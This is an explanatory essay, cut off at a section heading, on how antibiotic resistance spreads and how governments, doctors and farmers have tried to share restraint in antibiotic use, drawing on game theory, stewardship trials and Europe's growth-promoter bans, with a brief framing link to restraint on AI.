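# Global governance of antibiotic resistance and what it suggests for restraint on AI

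## How resistance spreads and why restraint is hard to share

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the evolved ability of bacteria and other microbes to survive drugs that used to kill them or stop their growth. Antibiotics, the drugs that act on bacteria, came into use in the 1940s. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel speech that careless use of the drug could make microbes resistant to it. In 1953 a penicillin-resistant strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and wound infections, spread around the world. Doctors now rely on antibiotics not only to treat infections but also to prevent them during surgery and chemotherapy. Farmers use them to treat sick animals and, in many countries, to make healthy ones grow faster.

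Antibiotic use gives resistant bacteria an advantage over other bacteria, and resistant bacteria move easily between people, farms and countries. Whoever takes the drug benefits now, but the drug later works a little less well, mostly for other people. For decades governments, doctors, farmers and drug companies have tried to share the burden of using antibiotics sparingly, with mixed results. Their experience is relevant to the debate over restraint on artificial intelligence, which would also require many parties to give up something useful for a shared benefit.

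### Selection, gene transfer and the cost of resistance

An infected patient might carry a billion bacteria, of which a thousand happen to have a mutation that protects them from a certain antibiotic. The drug kills all but one in a million of the others, leaving about a thousand susceptible bacteria alongside the thousand resistant ones. Often the immune system clears the remaining bacteria and the patient recovers. If it doesn't, nineteen doublings bring the population back to about a billion, half of them resistant, and a second course of the same drug kills only about half the population.

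Biologists call this process selection. In the example, the resistance mutation arose from a random copying error before treatment, and the drug then killed the susceptible cells that competed with the resistant ones. Each course multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible cells by a million, so it rises from one to a million to one to one after the first course, and to a million to one after the second. The ratio changes by the same amount whether or not the doctor was right to prescribe the drug. The drug also reaches harmless bacteria in the patient's gut and on the skin, so it selects for resistance in populations that nobody meant to treat.

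Those harmless bacteria matter because they can pass resistance to bacteria that cause disease. In horizontal gene transfer, a bacterium acquires genes from another bacterium, sometimes of a different species, instead of inheriting them from its parent cell. The genes often travel on plasmids, small loops of DNA that one bacterium can copy into another on contact. Viruses that infect bacteria also carry genes between them, and some bacteria pick up loose DNA from dead cells. A disease-causing strain can therefore become resistant in one step, without a new mutation of its own. One plasmid may also carry resistance genes against several drugs, so using any one of those drugs favours bacteria that resist all of them.

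Resistant bacteria usually grow more slowly than susceptible ones when no antibiotic is present. They may spend energy on a pump that expels the drug, or rely on an altered protein that works less well than the original. This disadvantage, called the fitness cost, suggests that if people stop using the drug, susceptible bacteria will displace resistant ones. How long that takes depends on the size of the disadvantage. Suppose a single course of treatment raises the ratio of resistant to susceptible cells from one to a million to one to one. If resistant cells then leave 1 percent fewer descendants in each generation, the ratio takes about 1,400 generations to return to its original level. If they leave 0.1 percent fewer, it takes nearly 14,000, and if they have no disadvantage, it never returns.

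Resistant bacteria often regain the growth they lost by becoming resistant. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* describes the classic experiment, in which the biologists Schrag and Perrot let streptomycin-resistant *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, evolve without the drug. Resistance persisted, contrary to their expectation, because the bacteria acquired compensatory mutations, changes elsewhere in their DNA that restored their growth without removing the resistance. Researchers have since used the same design with many other species and drugs. A 2026 review, *Molecular insights into antimicrobial resistance in human bacterial pathogens*, lists the tuberculosis bacterium among those in which resistant strains recover their fitness this way.

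Other work is more hopeful. *Rapid decline of bacterial drug-resistance in an antibiotic-free environment through phenotypic reversion* points out that most of the laboratory studies used bacteria with a single resistance mutation, whereas strains from patients usually carry several. In such strains, a further mutation can lower the fitness cost and also make the cell more vulnerable to the drug again, even though the original resistance mutation remains. An exact reversal of that mutation is rarer, because only one particular change in the DNA will undo it, while many different changes can compensate for its cost. *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply when compensatory mutations do not fully restore fitness costs* gives two conditions that favor reversal. The population has to produce enough mutations to include the right one, and reverting has to bring some advantage that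 compensation has not already supplied. Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. Resistance to colistin, an old antibiotic kept for human infections that resist almost everything else, fell in China after a ban on its use in animal feed, but attempts elsewhere to reduce resistance by halting the use of a drug have failed. Restraint is therefore most valuable before resistance becomes common, when it is also hardest to identify the people it would save.

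### How many people it kills

Most of the widely quoted death figures come from models. The main source, *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning that these people would have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infections. It also estimates that 4.71 million deaths were associated with resistance. This larger figure counts everyone who would have lived without the resistant infection, including patients who might have died even if it had been treatable. The estimates draw on 520 million records and cover 204 countries and territories, some of which supplied no data. To estimate what share of deaths involved sepsis and which kinds of infection led to them, the researchers had data from only 23 countries.

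The same model projects 1.91 million deaths directly attributable to resistance in 2050, and 8.22 million associated with it. The Review on Antimicrobial Resistance had earlier forecast 10 million deaths a year by 2050, a figure that was often repeated but drew criticism from scientists. *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, still relied on the 2021 estimates at a briefing in November 2026. The 39 million in the title is a cumulative total for the years to 2050.

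Fewer studies follow patients, and the largest one in Asia suggests the models underestimate deaths from resistance. *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi in August 2026, describes how researchers tracked 9,496 patients with severe infections caught in 41 hospitals. Within 28 days, 37.7 percent of those with resistant infections had died, compared with 30.0 percent of those with susceptible ones. After adjusting for age, underlying illness and other differences, the researchers attributed 19.8 percent of the deaths to resistance, compared with the 10.5 percent that earlier modelling had implied. The study covered only bloodstream infections and pneumonia in patients on ventilators, so its results don't justify doubling the global total.

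WHO's best-known figure measures the share of infections that resist treatment, not deaths. By 2023 one in six common bacterial infections was resistant, according to the WHO report covered in Gavi's *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns*. The figure is based on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections, so it is more reliable than a modelled estimate of deaths, but it reflects only places with laboratories. Shetty reports that in more than a quarter of countries, even the best-equipped laboratory cannot test for resistance in the bacteria WHO monitors.

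Deaths and resistance can also move in different directions. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from AMR fell by more than half among children under five, largely because fewer caught serious infections. Over the same period, they rose by more than 80 percent among people aged 70 and over. A fall in deaths is therefore poor evidence that people have used antibiotics more sparingly.

### What kind of good an antibiotic is

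Economists classify goods by whether it is practical to keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. This scheme goes back to the political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom. Weldon, Liddell and colleagues (2024) apply it to antibiotics in *Analyzing antimicrobial resistance as a series of collective action problems*.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves as much for others |
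|---|---|---|
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a packet of pills | Club good: a subscription service |
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: the power of antibiotics to cure | Public good: street lighting, published data on resistance |

Antibiotic pills are private goods, and factories can always make more of them. Their effectiveness, however, runs down with use and is a common-pool resource, like fisheries and groundwater. Writers on AMR often call it a global public good instead. Weldon and colleagues consider this a mistake with practical consequences, because the only concern with a public good is who will provide it, while a common-pool resource also needs rules about who may use it and how much. They concede that scientists cannot yet tell how much any given use depletes the pool.

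### Three games

Game theory reduces such situations to two players who each choose to cooperate or defect. For antibiotics, cooperating means restricting their use, and defecting means using them freely. Weldon and colleagues assign these payoffs in three of their games. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
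|---|---|---|---|
| Commons dilemma | 3 each | 0 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 1 each |
| Stag hunt | 5 each | 0 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector | 1 each |
| Weakest link | 2 each | 0 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector | 1 each |

In the commons dilemma, two neighbouring farmers each choose whether to hold back on antibiotics or use them freely. If one holds back, the other gets 5 by using them freely and 3 by holding back. If one uses them freely, the other gets 1 by doing the same and nothing by holding back. Each farmer does better with free use either way, so both choose it and end up with 1, although each could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a farmer who is certain the neighbour will hold back gains 2 from free use, compared with 1 if the neighbour also uses antibiotics freely.

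This used to be called the "tragedy of the commons". Weldon and colleagues drop the word "tragedy" because Elinor Ostrom and others found many communities that manage shared resources well. One reason they can is that their members deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two farmers face the same choice every year, and each will stop cooperating for good once the other has cheated. A cheat then gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every year that follows, so holding back is better if a payoff next year counts for at least half as much as one now. But the threat only works on cheats who get caught, and the damage from overusing antibiotics builds up unseen and from many sources at once.

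The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. In this game, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best to cooperate too, earning 5 instead of 2, and only a player who expects defection should defect. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and the players' expectations determine which one they reach. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate if they think the chance that the other will cooperate is better than one in four.

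In the weakest-link game, the chance that the other player makes a high effort has to be better than one in two, because low effort earns a safe 1 whatever the other player does. The required confidence in each player rises with the number of players. If the good outcome needed all 194 WHO member states, a government would have to believe that each of the other 193 was about 99.6 percent likely to do its part before joining in was worthwhile. The stag hunt and the weakest link are mathematically similar, and Weldon and colleagues distinguish them mainly by what goes wrong. In their account, weakest-link problems often persist because some players lack the means to contribute, and past a certain point a rich player gains more from paying for a poor player's effort than from adding to its own.

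### Nine problems

In Weldon and colleagues' reading, all of these games describe AMR, and so do some others. They identified nine problems by asking, for each of the main tasks in dealing with resistance, what kind of good was at stake, whether the difficulty lay in providing it or in using it, and what the payoffs were.

| The task that falls short | Kind of good | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Conserving the drugs that still work | Common-pool resource | Commons dilemma |
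| Developing new drugs | Common-pool resource | Volunteer's dilemma |
| Getting effective drugs to everyone | Common-pool resource | Weakest link |
| Tracking resistance in every country | Public good | Weakest link |
| Agreeing on common methods of tracking | Public good | Pure coordination |
| The same, where some countries must pay to switch methods | Public good | Stag hunt |
| Getting diagnostic tests and alternative treatments to everyone | Public good | Weakest link |
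| Inventing better tests, treatments and tracking methods | Public good | Volunteer's dilemma |
| Preventing infections everywhere | Public good | Weakest link |

In a volunteer's dilemma, one or a few players could do the job for everyone, but each waits for another to do it. This is one way to look at the shortage of new antibiotics. Pure coordination is the easy case, in which everyone gains from a common standard and no one cares much which standard it is.

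The exact number is somewhat arbitrary. The list counts agreement on tracking methods twice, depending on who bears the cost, and someone else could reasonably count seven problems or twelve. The reason for splitting AMR up is more persuasive, which is that a remedy for one problem does little for another and can do harm. Strict limits on use protect the drugs that still work, but they also shrink the market for any new drug and can put treatment out of reach of people who need it. Wide access without diagnosis or supervision makes the drugs less effective. Weldon and colleagues offer Covid-19 vaccines as a comparison. A handful of companies and governments solved the volunteer's dilemma by developing the vaccines, but the world then failed at the weakest-link problem of getting them to poor countries.

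The remedies they propose vary accordingly. For conservation, they want enforceable limits, such as quotas and dates for phasing out unnecessary uses, and some assurance that others are keeping to them. For new drugs, they suggest that countries pay into a common fund according to their means, as with the fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For weakest-link problems, they want rich countries to spend money on clinics, laboratories and sanitation abroad. In a shorter piece, *How Can Environmental Governance Help Us Tackle Antimicrobial Resistance*, Weldon, Liddell and Outterson also consider tools from climate policy, such as taxes and tradable permits, but warn that a tax on antibiotic use might work in one setting and fail in another.

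### Too little as well as too much

The need to get drugs to everyone complicates restraint. Weldon and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that 5.7 million people die each year of infections that existing drugs could have treated. That is about five times the number of deaths directly attributable to resistance. The two figures come from different methods, so the ratio is rough, but only a very large error would reverse their order. More than two billion people lack access to effective medicines. For them antibiotics are hardly a common-pool resource, because price, patents and missing supply lines keep them from getting the drugs.

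Lack of access breeds resistance too. Untreated infections spread, and patients who can afford only part of a course, or who buy substandard pills, expose their bacteria to doses too weak to kill them all. The Asian hospital study also suggests that access matters. Gavi reports that in the high-income hospitals, patients with resistant infections were about as likely to survive as patients with susceptible ones, and that resistance raised the risk of death most in the poorer countries. In the model behind the 2021 death estimates, better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, including deaths not caused by resistance. A successful run of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the large group that includes many of the most resistant hospital infections, would avert 11.1 million.

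So requiring every country to use fewer antibiotics would be wrong for many of them. High users would have to cut back while low users used more, and any scheme for sharing restraint has to specify which countries are in each group.

### The weaker-link view

An older analysis, Sandler and Arce's *A conceptual framework for understanding global and transnational public goods for health* (2002), treats AMR as a single problem and is more optimistic about how governments will behave. It classifies health activities partly by how individual contributions combine into a total, and places the containment of resistance among weaker-link goods, which are shared benefits that depend most on the smallest contributions. This is less demanding than a weakest-link good, where contributions above the lowest level add nothing.

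Suppose one country makes an effort of 4 and another an effort of 1. If the benefit is the sum of their efforts, it is 5, and an extra unit of effort is worth the same from either country. If only the weakest link counts, the benefit is 1, and the stronger country's extra work is wasted. A weaker-link good lies in between. One way to represent it is to multiply the efforts and take the square root, which gives a benefit of 2. Another unit from the stronger country raises that to 2.24, while another unit from the weaker one raises it to 2.83. The stronger country still gains by doing more, but the same effort does more good in the weaker one.

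On this view, a country that curbs its own misuse of antibiotics delays resistance at home even if its neighbours do nothing, and it gains more if they act too. Some governments will therefore move first, and many others will do their share if they see enough countries doing theirs. Governments need information about one another, and those that cannot manage alone also need money and expertise. Penalties matter much less than in a commons dilemma, where each party gains by cheating whatever the others do.

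The two diagnoses conflict less than they appear to, because they fit different decision-makers. A farmer who gives up antibiotics bears the whole cost and will never notice the effect on resistance, which is the commons dilemma. A government is responsible for millions of patients and keeps a good part of the benefit within its borders, so its payoffs may be closer to those of the stag hunt. But it still has to get its farmers and doctors to comply, and assurance that other countries are cooperating doesn't change what a farmer earns by continuing to use antibiotics.

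## Limiting antibiotic use in hospitals and clinics

### Fleming's warning and the Penicillin Act

Near the end of his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming described an imaginary Mr X who buys penicillin to treat his own sore throat. Mr X takes too little to kill the streptococci, and they become resistant. He then infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. Fleming blamed Mr X for her death and drew the moral "If you use penicillin, use enough."

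In Fleming's story, careless use harms someone other than the user, which is still the main reason for limiting antibiotics. His advice now looks incomplete, because he worried about doses that were too small and patients who treated themselves, but full doses from a doctor also favour resistant bacteria.

Britain at first controlled penicillin because it was scarce. When the shortage ended, the health minister, Aneurin Bevan, wanted to keep some controls because he feared resistance. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1947), the official record of Parliament, he told the Commons that Fleming and three other specialists unanimously saw grave dangers in unrestricted sale. Bevan did not want quacks selling penicillin lipstick, rouge and waistbands. Other members mentioned resistant venereal disease among soldiers in Italy and Japan. Sir John Mellor objected that controlling a medicine that was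 neither a poison nor a dangerous drug was a novel step, and that knowledge of penicillin was in its infancy. He wanted the law to expire after five years, but the Commons rejected the time limit.

The Penicillin Act 1947 allowed only doctors, dentists, vets and people acting under their direction to supply the drug, according to a minister's later summary in Hansard (1951). The government deliberately left bulk sales and exports unrestricted because Britain had plenty of penicillin. The Act therefore did nothing about misuse abroad, although resistant bacteria could travel back to Britain.

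It also did not restrict doctors' prescribing. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, notes that within a few years of 1945 most *Staphylococcus aureus* infections in hospitals resisted penicillin, while resistant strains were still rare elsewhere. Medical staff gave most penicillin by injection, and no oral form was on sale until 1951. Resistance therefore first became common where a ban on self-treatment made the least difference. Research interest in the problem nevertheless declined in the 1950s, possibly because companies were discovering new antibiotics so quickly. In 1953 Parliament amended the Act to allow antibiotics in animal feed.

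Norway restricted the choice of drugs as well as their sale. From 1941, its "need clause" made medical need a condition for approving a drug. *Less Is More*, a history of the policy, describes how Karl Evang, the director of health, interpreted need strictly after the war and made the final decision on each drug at monthly meetings. He faced harsh public criticism in the late 1940s for restricting certain antibiotics but stayed in office until 1972.

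### The tools of stewardship

Stewardship means organised efforts to use antibiotics only when needed, and with the right drug, dose and duration. It goes further than sales laws, which determine who may supply an antibiotic, because it tries to improve each decision to use one.

Suppose a patient arrives in hospital with a fever and a suspected lung infection. The doctor doesn't yet know whether bacteria are the cause, or which kind, but waiting could be fatal, so the doctor starts treatment with a guess. Treatment guidelines improve the guess by specifying which drug to try first, the dose and the duration. If the doctor wants a drug that the hospital holds back, an infection specialist has to approve it first. Meanwhile a laboratory grows bacteria from a sample and tests which drugs stop them, often over a couple of days. The doctor can then switch to a drug that affects fewer kinds of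 bacteria, or stop treatment if the patient doesn't need it. In an audit, a specialist or pharmacist reviews the prescription, often within a few days, and tells the doctor what to change.

A general practitioner (GP) has fewer of these tools. The consultation lasts minutes, and the patient usually leaves before a laboratory can return a result. One compromise is the delayed prescription, which the patient takes to a pharmacy only if the symptoms persist or get worse.

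In 2017 WHO sorted antibiotics into three classes to compare drugs as well as doses. Access drugs, such as amoxicillin, are the first choice for most common infections. Watch drugs are more likely to promote resistance, and doctors should save them for conditions that simpler drugs won't cure. Reserve drugs are the last resort against the most resistant infections. In 2024 governments at the United Nations adopted a target for Access drugs to make up at least 70 percent of global antibiotic use by 2030.

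This target concerns the mix of drugs, not the amount. A country where 60 of every 100 doses are Access drugs could reach 70 percent by adding 34 Access doses for every 100 doses it now uses, without cutting any others. That suits countries where people get too few antibiotics, but it means progress towards the target is weak evidence of restraint.

### Changing what hospital doctors prescribe

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, has assembled the largest body of research on hospital stewardship. Its *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics* summarises the 2017 review by Davey and colleagues, which covers 221 studies, 58 of them randomised trials. Most of the studies came from North America or Europe. The main results all come from the randomised trials.

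| Outcome | Usual care | With stewardship | Trials | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment follows the hospital's policy | 43% | 58% | 29 | 23,394 |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | 11.0 days | about 9 days | 14 | 3,318 |
| Deaths | 11% | 11% | 28 | 15,827 |
| Length of hospital stay | – | 1.1 days shorter | 15 | 3,834 |

The equal death rates matter because a doctor who withholds an antibiotic takes a risk with one patient to protect others who can't be identified. In these trials, any added risk of death was too small to detect. Many of the trials had design weaknesses, but the main results were similar in the better ones. The reviewers concluded that more trials comparing stewardship with no stewardship were unlikely to change the findings.

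They also compared restriction, which relies on rules such as approval before use, with enablement, which relies on advice or feedback. Both improved compliance, and rules worked better when combined with advice. However, seven studies raised concerns that rules delayed treatment or damaged trust between infection specialists and ward doctors. Feedback made advice more effective, but only 4 of the 23 randomised trials of enablement included feedback.

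Much less is known about poorer countries. Van Dijck, Vlieghe and Cox (2018), in *Antibiotic stewardship interventions in hospitals in low-and middle-income countries*, found only 27 suitable studies and judged that 24 of them had a medium or high risk of bias.

### Whether resistance falls too

It is harder to tell whether better prescribing reduces resistance. Across 11 studies in the Cochrane review, resistant Gram-negative bacteria fell by a median of 13 percent, but the middle half of the results ranged from a 35 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. The reviewers rated this evidence as very uncertain.

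*Effect of antibiotic stewardship on the incidence of infection and colonisation* (Baur, Gladstone and colleagues, 2017), published a few months later, reached a more favourable conclusion. It combined 32 hospital studies from 20 countries, covering about nine million patient-days, and compared the rate of resistant bacteria before and after each stewardship programme began. In one study, laboratories found resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which often infects hospital patients, 44 times in 220,474 patient-days before the programme and 13 times in 261,318 afterwards. The rate fell by 75 percent, from 0.20 to 0.05 per thousand patient-days.

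On average across the studies, Gram-negative bacteria that resist several drugs fell by 51 percent, and MRSA, a resistant form of *S. aureus*, fell by 37 percent. Infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives when antibiotics kill its competitors, fell by 32 percent. Other resistant bacteria, including vancomycin-resistant enterococci, showed no clear change. Results varied widely between hospitals, and in one Czech hospital MRSA rose from one case to fifteen.

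Most of the studies had no comparison group. A hospital that starts a programme during an outbreak will probably see cases fall later whether or not the programme works, and Baur and colleagues acknowledge that existing trends could explain some of the effect. When they broke the results down by study design, the simple before-and-after studies showed a 34 percent fall in resistance. Six studies used a stronger design, the interrupted time series, which takes repeated measurements before and after a programme starts to separate its effect from existing trends. Together they showed a 20 percent rise in resistance, which could have been due to chance.

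Among hospitals that improved prescribing, resistance fell by 66 percent where they also improved hand hygiene and by 17 percent where they didn't. Hand washing stops resistant bacteria from passing between patients regardless of how many antibiotics they take, which makes the effect of stewardship harder to isolate. *Carefully managed antibiotic use could halve antibiotic resistant infections*, a summary from Britain's health research funder, NIHR, takes its title from the most favourable of these results. The evidence that stewardship safely reduces unnecessary use is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces resistance.

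### England's letters to doctors

About 80 percent of antibiotic prescribing in the UK takes place outside hospitals, in primary care, where no infection specialist is at hand. In 2014 English health officials tested whether a letter to GPs could reduce prescribing. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, which covered 1,581 general practices whose prescribing was in the top 20 percent for their area, after adjusting for the age and sex of their patients. England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to every GP in a randomly chosen half of these practices, telling them that 80 percent of local practices prescribed fewer antibiotics than theirs did. The letter also suggested that they advise patients on self-care, offer delayed prescriptions, and discuss the problem with colleagues.

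Over the next six months, practices that got the letter dispensed 127.0 antibiotic items per thousand patients, compared with 131.3 in the control group, a reduction of 3.3 percent, or about 73,000 items, for little more than the price of postage. The letter combined a comparison, a prominent sender and practical advice, so it is unclear from the trial which persuaded the doctors. In a second test, half of the practices received posters and leaflets discouraging patients from asking for antibiotics they didn't need, which made no significant difference.

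The Chief Medical Officer kept writing to high prescribers every winter. *Using text and charts to provide social norm feedback to general practices* (Gold, Sallis and colleagues, 2022) cites an evaluation of the 2016–17 letter that found a 3.7 percent reduction in prescribing, so the effect had not worn off after two years. England also set national targets. The limit for overall prescribing, adjusted for each practice's patients, fell by 17 percent when new targets replaced those for 2017–2019. Another target capped broad-spectrum drugs, which act on many kinds of bacteria, at 10 percent of prescriptions.

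In 2018 Gold and colleagues tried to improve the letters in three trials covering 1,851 practices. In two of them, a letter about broad-spectrum drugs did no better than the usual letter or no letter. In the third, adding a bar chart to the usual letter had no effect. Yet prescribing was falling in all three trials. The letters, the targets and a publicity campaign that autumn may all have contributed, but the trials can't separate their effects.

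A similar letter in Australia reduced prescribing by 12.3 percent. It included a bar chart and showed doctors their own prescribing figures, whereas England has figures only for whole practices. Since a chart made no difference in England, the personal figures are a more likely explanation than the chart. Even the Australian reduction is modest compared with the share of English primary care prescribing that is inappropriate, estimated at up to 23 percent in modelling cited by Gold and colleagues.

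### World consumption

Researchers measure antibiotic use in defined daily doses, a unit WHO sets for each drug at roughly what an adult would usually take in a day. *Global antibiotic consumption and usage in humans, 2000–18* estimates that consumption in high-income countries barely changed over those years, at about 21 doses per thousand people per day. In low- and middle-income countries it rose by 76 percent, from 7.4 to 13.1. High-income countries still used over 50 percent more per person in 2018. Some of the increase in poorer countries was surely desirable, given how many people die for lack of antibiotics.

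*Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023 and future projections through 2030* (Klein, Impalli and colleagues, 2024) reports that consumption in 67 countries fell during the Covid-19 pandemic and then rebounded, most of all in middle-income countries. *Antibiotic-Induced Genotoxicity*, a later review, reports that consumption in the 67 countries rose 16 percent, from 29.5 billion doses in 2016 to 34.3 billion in 2023. Klein and colleagues estimate that the whole world consumed 49.3 billion doses in 2023 and project 75.1 billion in 2030 if the trend continues.

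WHO collects its own figures from governments. According to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, 60 countries and territories reported a combined 16.6 billion doses for 2022, and most missed the Access target. The median was 18.3 doses per thousand people per day. Comparisons between countries need care because some report only part of their use. In WHO's data up to 2023, shown in Our World in Data's *Antibiotic consumption rate* (2026), Germany's figures cover only use outside hospitals, and the United Kingdom's cover only use in the public sector.

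Some countries have more infections to treat, so high consumption is not necessarily overuse. A study in *The Lancet Public Health* in July 2026 tried to allow for this by estimating how many antibiotics each country needs. The Pioneer's *Almost all countries overuse antibiotics, contributing to drug resistance* (2026) explains that the researchers grouped countries by factors such as poverty, infectious disease and resistance. They estimated that the world needed about one course per person per year, and that 77 percent of courses should have been Access drugs. They compared these needs with actual use in the 67 countries and territories that had data. Total use was higher than expected in 72 percent of them, and use of Watch drugs was higher than expected in 99 percent. More than half used too few Reserve drugs, so some patients with the most resistant infections may have gone without effective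 treatment. The "expected" level is a modelled estimate, but errors in a few countries would not easily explain an excess of Watch drugs in nearly all of them.

*Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) compared antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries from 2000 to 2018. It estimates that cutting use by 10 percent would prevent 38,000 deaths from resistance each year, about 3 percent of the 1.14 million in the main global estimate. Lower use might save fewer lives than these figures suggest. The calculation depends on correlations between countries, and poorer countries supplied little of the data. Resistance was also already widespread during the period studied, so the results are little help in judging the value of protecting a new drug from the start.

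### Why the gains stay local

A hospital that runs a stewardship programme keeps much of the benefit. It spends less on drugs, its patients go home earlier, and if resistant infections become rarer, its own wards are among the first to benefit. It also has authority over the doctors whose prescribing it wants to change. Even so, NIHR lists shortages of staff and money among the obstacles, along with colleagues' influence on which drugs doctors choose.

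Elsewhere, a clinic or pharmacy may earn money from the antibiotics it supplies, so each refusal loses a sale for both it and the drug's maker. An English GP usually has no financial stake in a prescription, which makes a letter from the Chief Medical Officer easier to follow.

Patients also push doctors towards prescribing. *Prevention of antibiotic resistance*, a review, cites British figures that nine in ten GPs feel under pressure to prescribe antibiotics, and that 97 percent of patients who ask for them get them. Refusing takes time and may disappoint the patient, while neither doctor nor patient sees the resistance that a single prescription causes. The failure of the English posters suggests that printed advice in the waiting room does little to relieve the pressure.

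Many health systems also lack the equipment and records that stewardship needs. In a 2026 self-assessment survey of governments, only 36 percent of countries had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Without tests, doctors have to keep guessing, and a broad-spectrum drug is the safer guess for the patient. Just over half of countries had a system for monitoring national antibiotic use. England knew which high-prescribing practices to send letters to only because it already had monthly figures for every practice.

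Most of these tools don't reach people who buy antibiotics without a prescription. *Trends in Antimicrobial Consumption in Pakistan (2016‐2028)* lists unregulated sales, overuse of broad-spectrum drugs and weak stewardship among the country's main problems. Britain addressed unregulated sales in 1947 by putting doctors in charge of supply, but this requires enough doctors. Where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away or charges more than a family can pay, strictly enforcing a prescription rule would deny antibiotics to people with pneumonia as well as people with colds.

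## Europe's bans on antibiotics as growth promoters

Growth promoters are antibiotics that farmers feed to healthy animals in low doses to make them gain weight faster. They should be easier to give up than medical antibiotics because they treat no illness, whereas a limit on medical prescribing always risks denying treatment to someone who needs it. In 1969, a British report first recommended banning some of the growth promoters already in use, but the European Union's complete ban came 37 years later, in 2006.

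### From factory waste to pig feed

In 1949 Thomas Jukes and E. L. Stokstad at the American company Lederle Laboratories were looking for a cheap source of vitamin B12 for animal feed. They tried the waste from making chlortetracycline, an antibiotic, and found that traces of the drug in it made animals grow faster. Lederle was soon selling the waste by the tank car (Kirchhelle 2018, *Pharming animals*).

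Britain's ministers wanted farmers to use antibiotics to produce more meat from less imported feed. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) traces the decision through government archives. British feeding trials had been disappointing, and one official noted that nobody seemed to know how the drugs worked. Health officials warned that indiscriminate use was exactly what the Penicillin Act was meant to prevent. Raphael Braude, an animal nutritionist, replied that if penicillin stopped working, doctors and vets could turn to other antibiotics. The agriculture minister, Tom Dugdale, privately called the plan a medical experiment. In 1953 Parliament nevertheless let farmers buy feed containing penicillin or chlortetracycline without a prescription. By 1958, up to half of Britain's pigs may have been eating antibiotics.

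### The Swann report and its gaps

The best early evidence of harm came from Ephraim Saul Anderson, a bacteriologist at Britain's public health laboratories who tracked *Salmonella typhimurium*, a cause of food poisoning. In the six months to April 1963, his laboratory examined six samples of a strain called type 29, and one was resistant to antibiotics. In the same months two years later, it examined 800, and 784 were resistant. Investigators traced most of the outbreaks to a Sussex dealer who sold very young calves with six weeks' supply of medicated feed. The feed contained many of the drugs the strain resisted, but officials had no power to stop the sales.

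Anderson also showed that the strain carried much of its resistance on plasmids, which undercut an official committee's 1962 assumption that each drug selected only for resistance to itself. He wanted farmers to stop preventive use as well as growth promotion, at least for a time, because nobody knew whether resistance would die out if they waited.

The government acted only after the public became alarmed. In late 1967 resistant *E. coli* killed 15 babies in and around Middlesbrough, and the BBC linked the deaths to farm antibiotics, although the strain's origin was uncertain. Ministers appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann and left out Anderson, whose outspokenness worried the health and agriculture ministries.

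The Swann committee recommended in 1969 that farmers use an antibiotic for growth only if it was economically worthwhile, had little or no use in treatment, and did not make medical drugs less effective. Penicillin and the tetracyclines did not meet these conditions, and Britain banned them as growth promoters in 1971. The committee could not measure the danger, but it refused to let what it called the "cry for more research" delay action. Other western European countries adopted similar bans in the 1970s.

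However, the committee did not restrict prescriptions. Farmers could no longer buy low-dose penicillin feed without one, but a vet could prescribe the same drug at a higher dose and earn a 50 percent markup on it. The committee also named virginiamycin and zinc bacitracin as acceptable substitutes for the banned drugs because doctors hardly used them. That judgment reflected the medicine of 1969, and thirty years later doctors wanted a relative of virginiamycin for some of their most resistant infections.

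No one properly checked whether the policy worked. A new advisory body had no money or power, and officials disbanded it in the early 1980s. Antibiotic use dipped briefly and then rose again. By the mid-1970s, internal studies had found that the partial ban had not reduced resistance, but officials withheld them and kept recommending the policy to other countries. British animals, including pets, received about 337 tonnes of antibiotics in 2016, twice the Swann committee's estimate for 1967.

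### Sweden's farmers ask for a ban

Sweden was the first country to ban all growth promoters, in 1986. Almost all feed for its pigs and broiler chickens contained them at the time, but the Federation of Swedish Farmers itself requested the ban in 1984, according to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*. Newspapers and the children's author Astrid Lindgren were calling for tighter limits, and farmers wanted consumers to trust Swedish meat. A farmer who gave up growth promoters alone would have borne the cost while all farmers shared the improved reputation, a problem the law solved by binding every Swedish farmer at once.

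Some farmers replaced growth promoters with higher preventive doses, so the ban alone did not end their dependence on antibiotics. Continued criticism helped bring about an animal welfare law that required more space, later weaning and straw bedding for pigs. The law addressed one reason farmers had needed the drugs, since early weaning and crowding make piglets more likely to fall ill.

### Denmark's experiment

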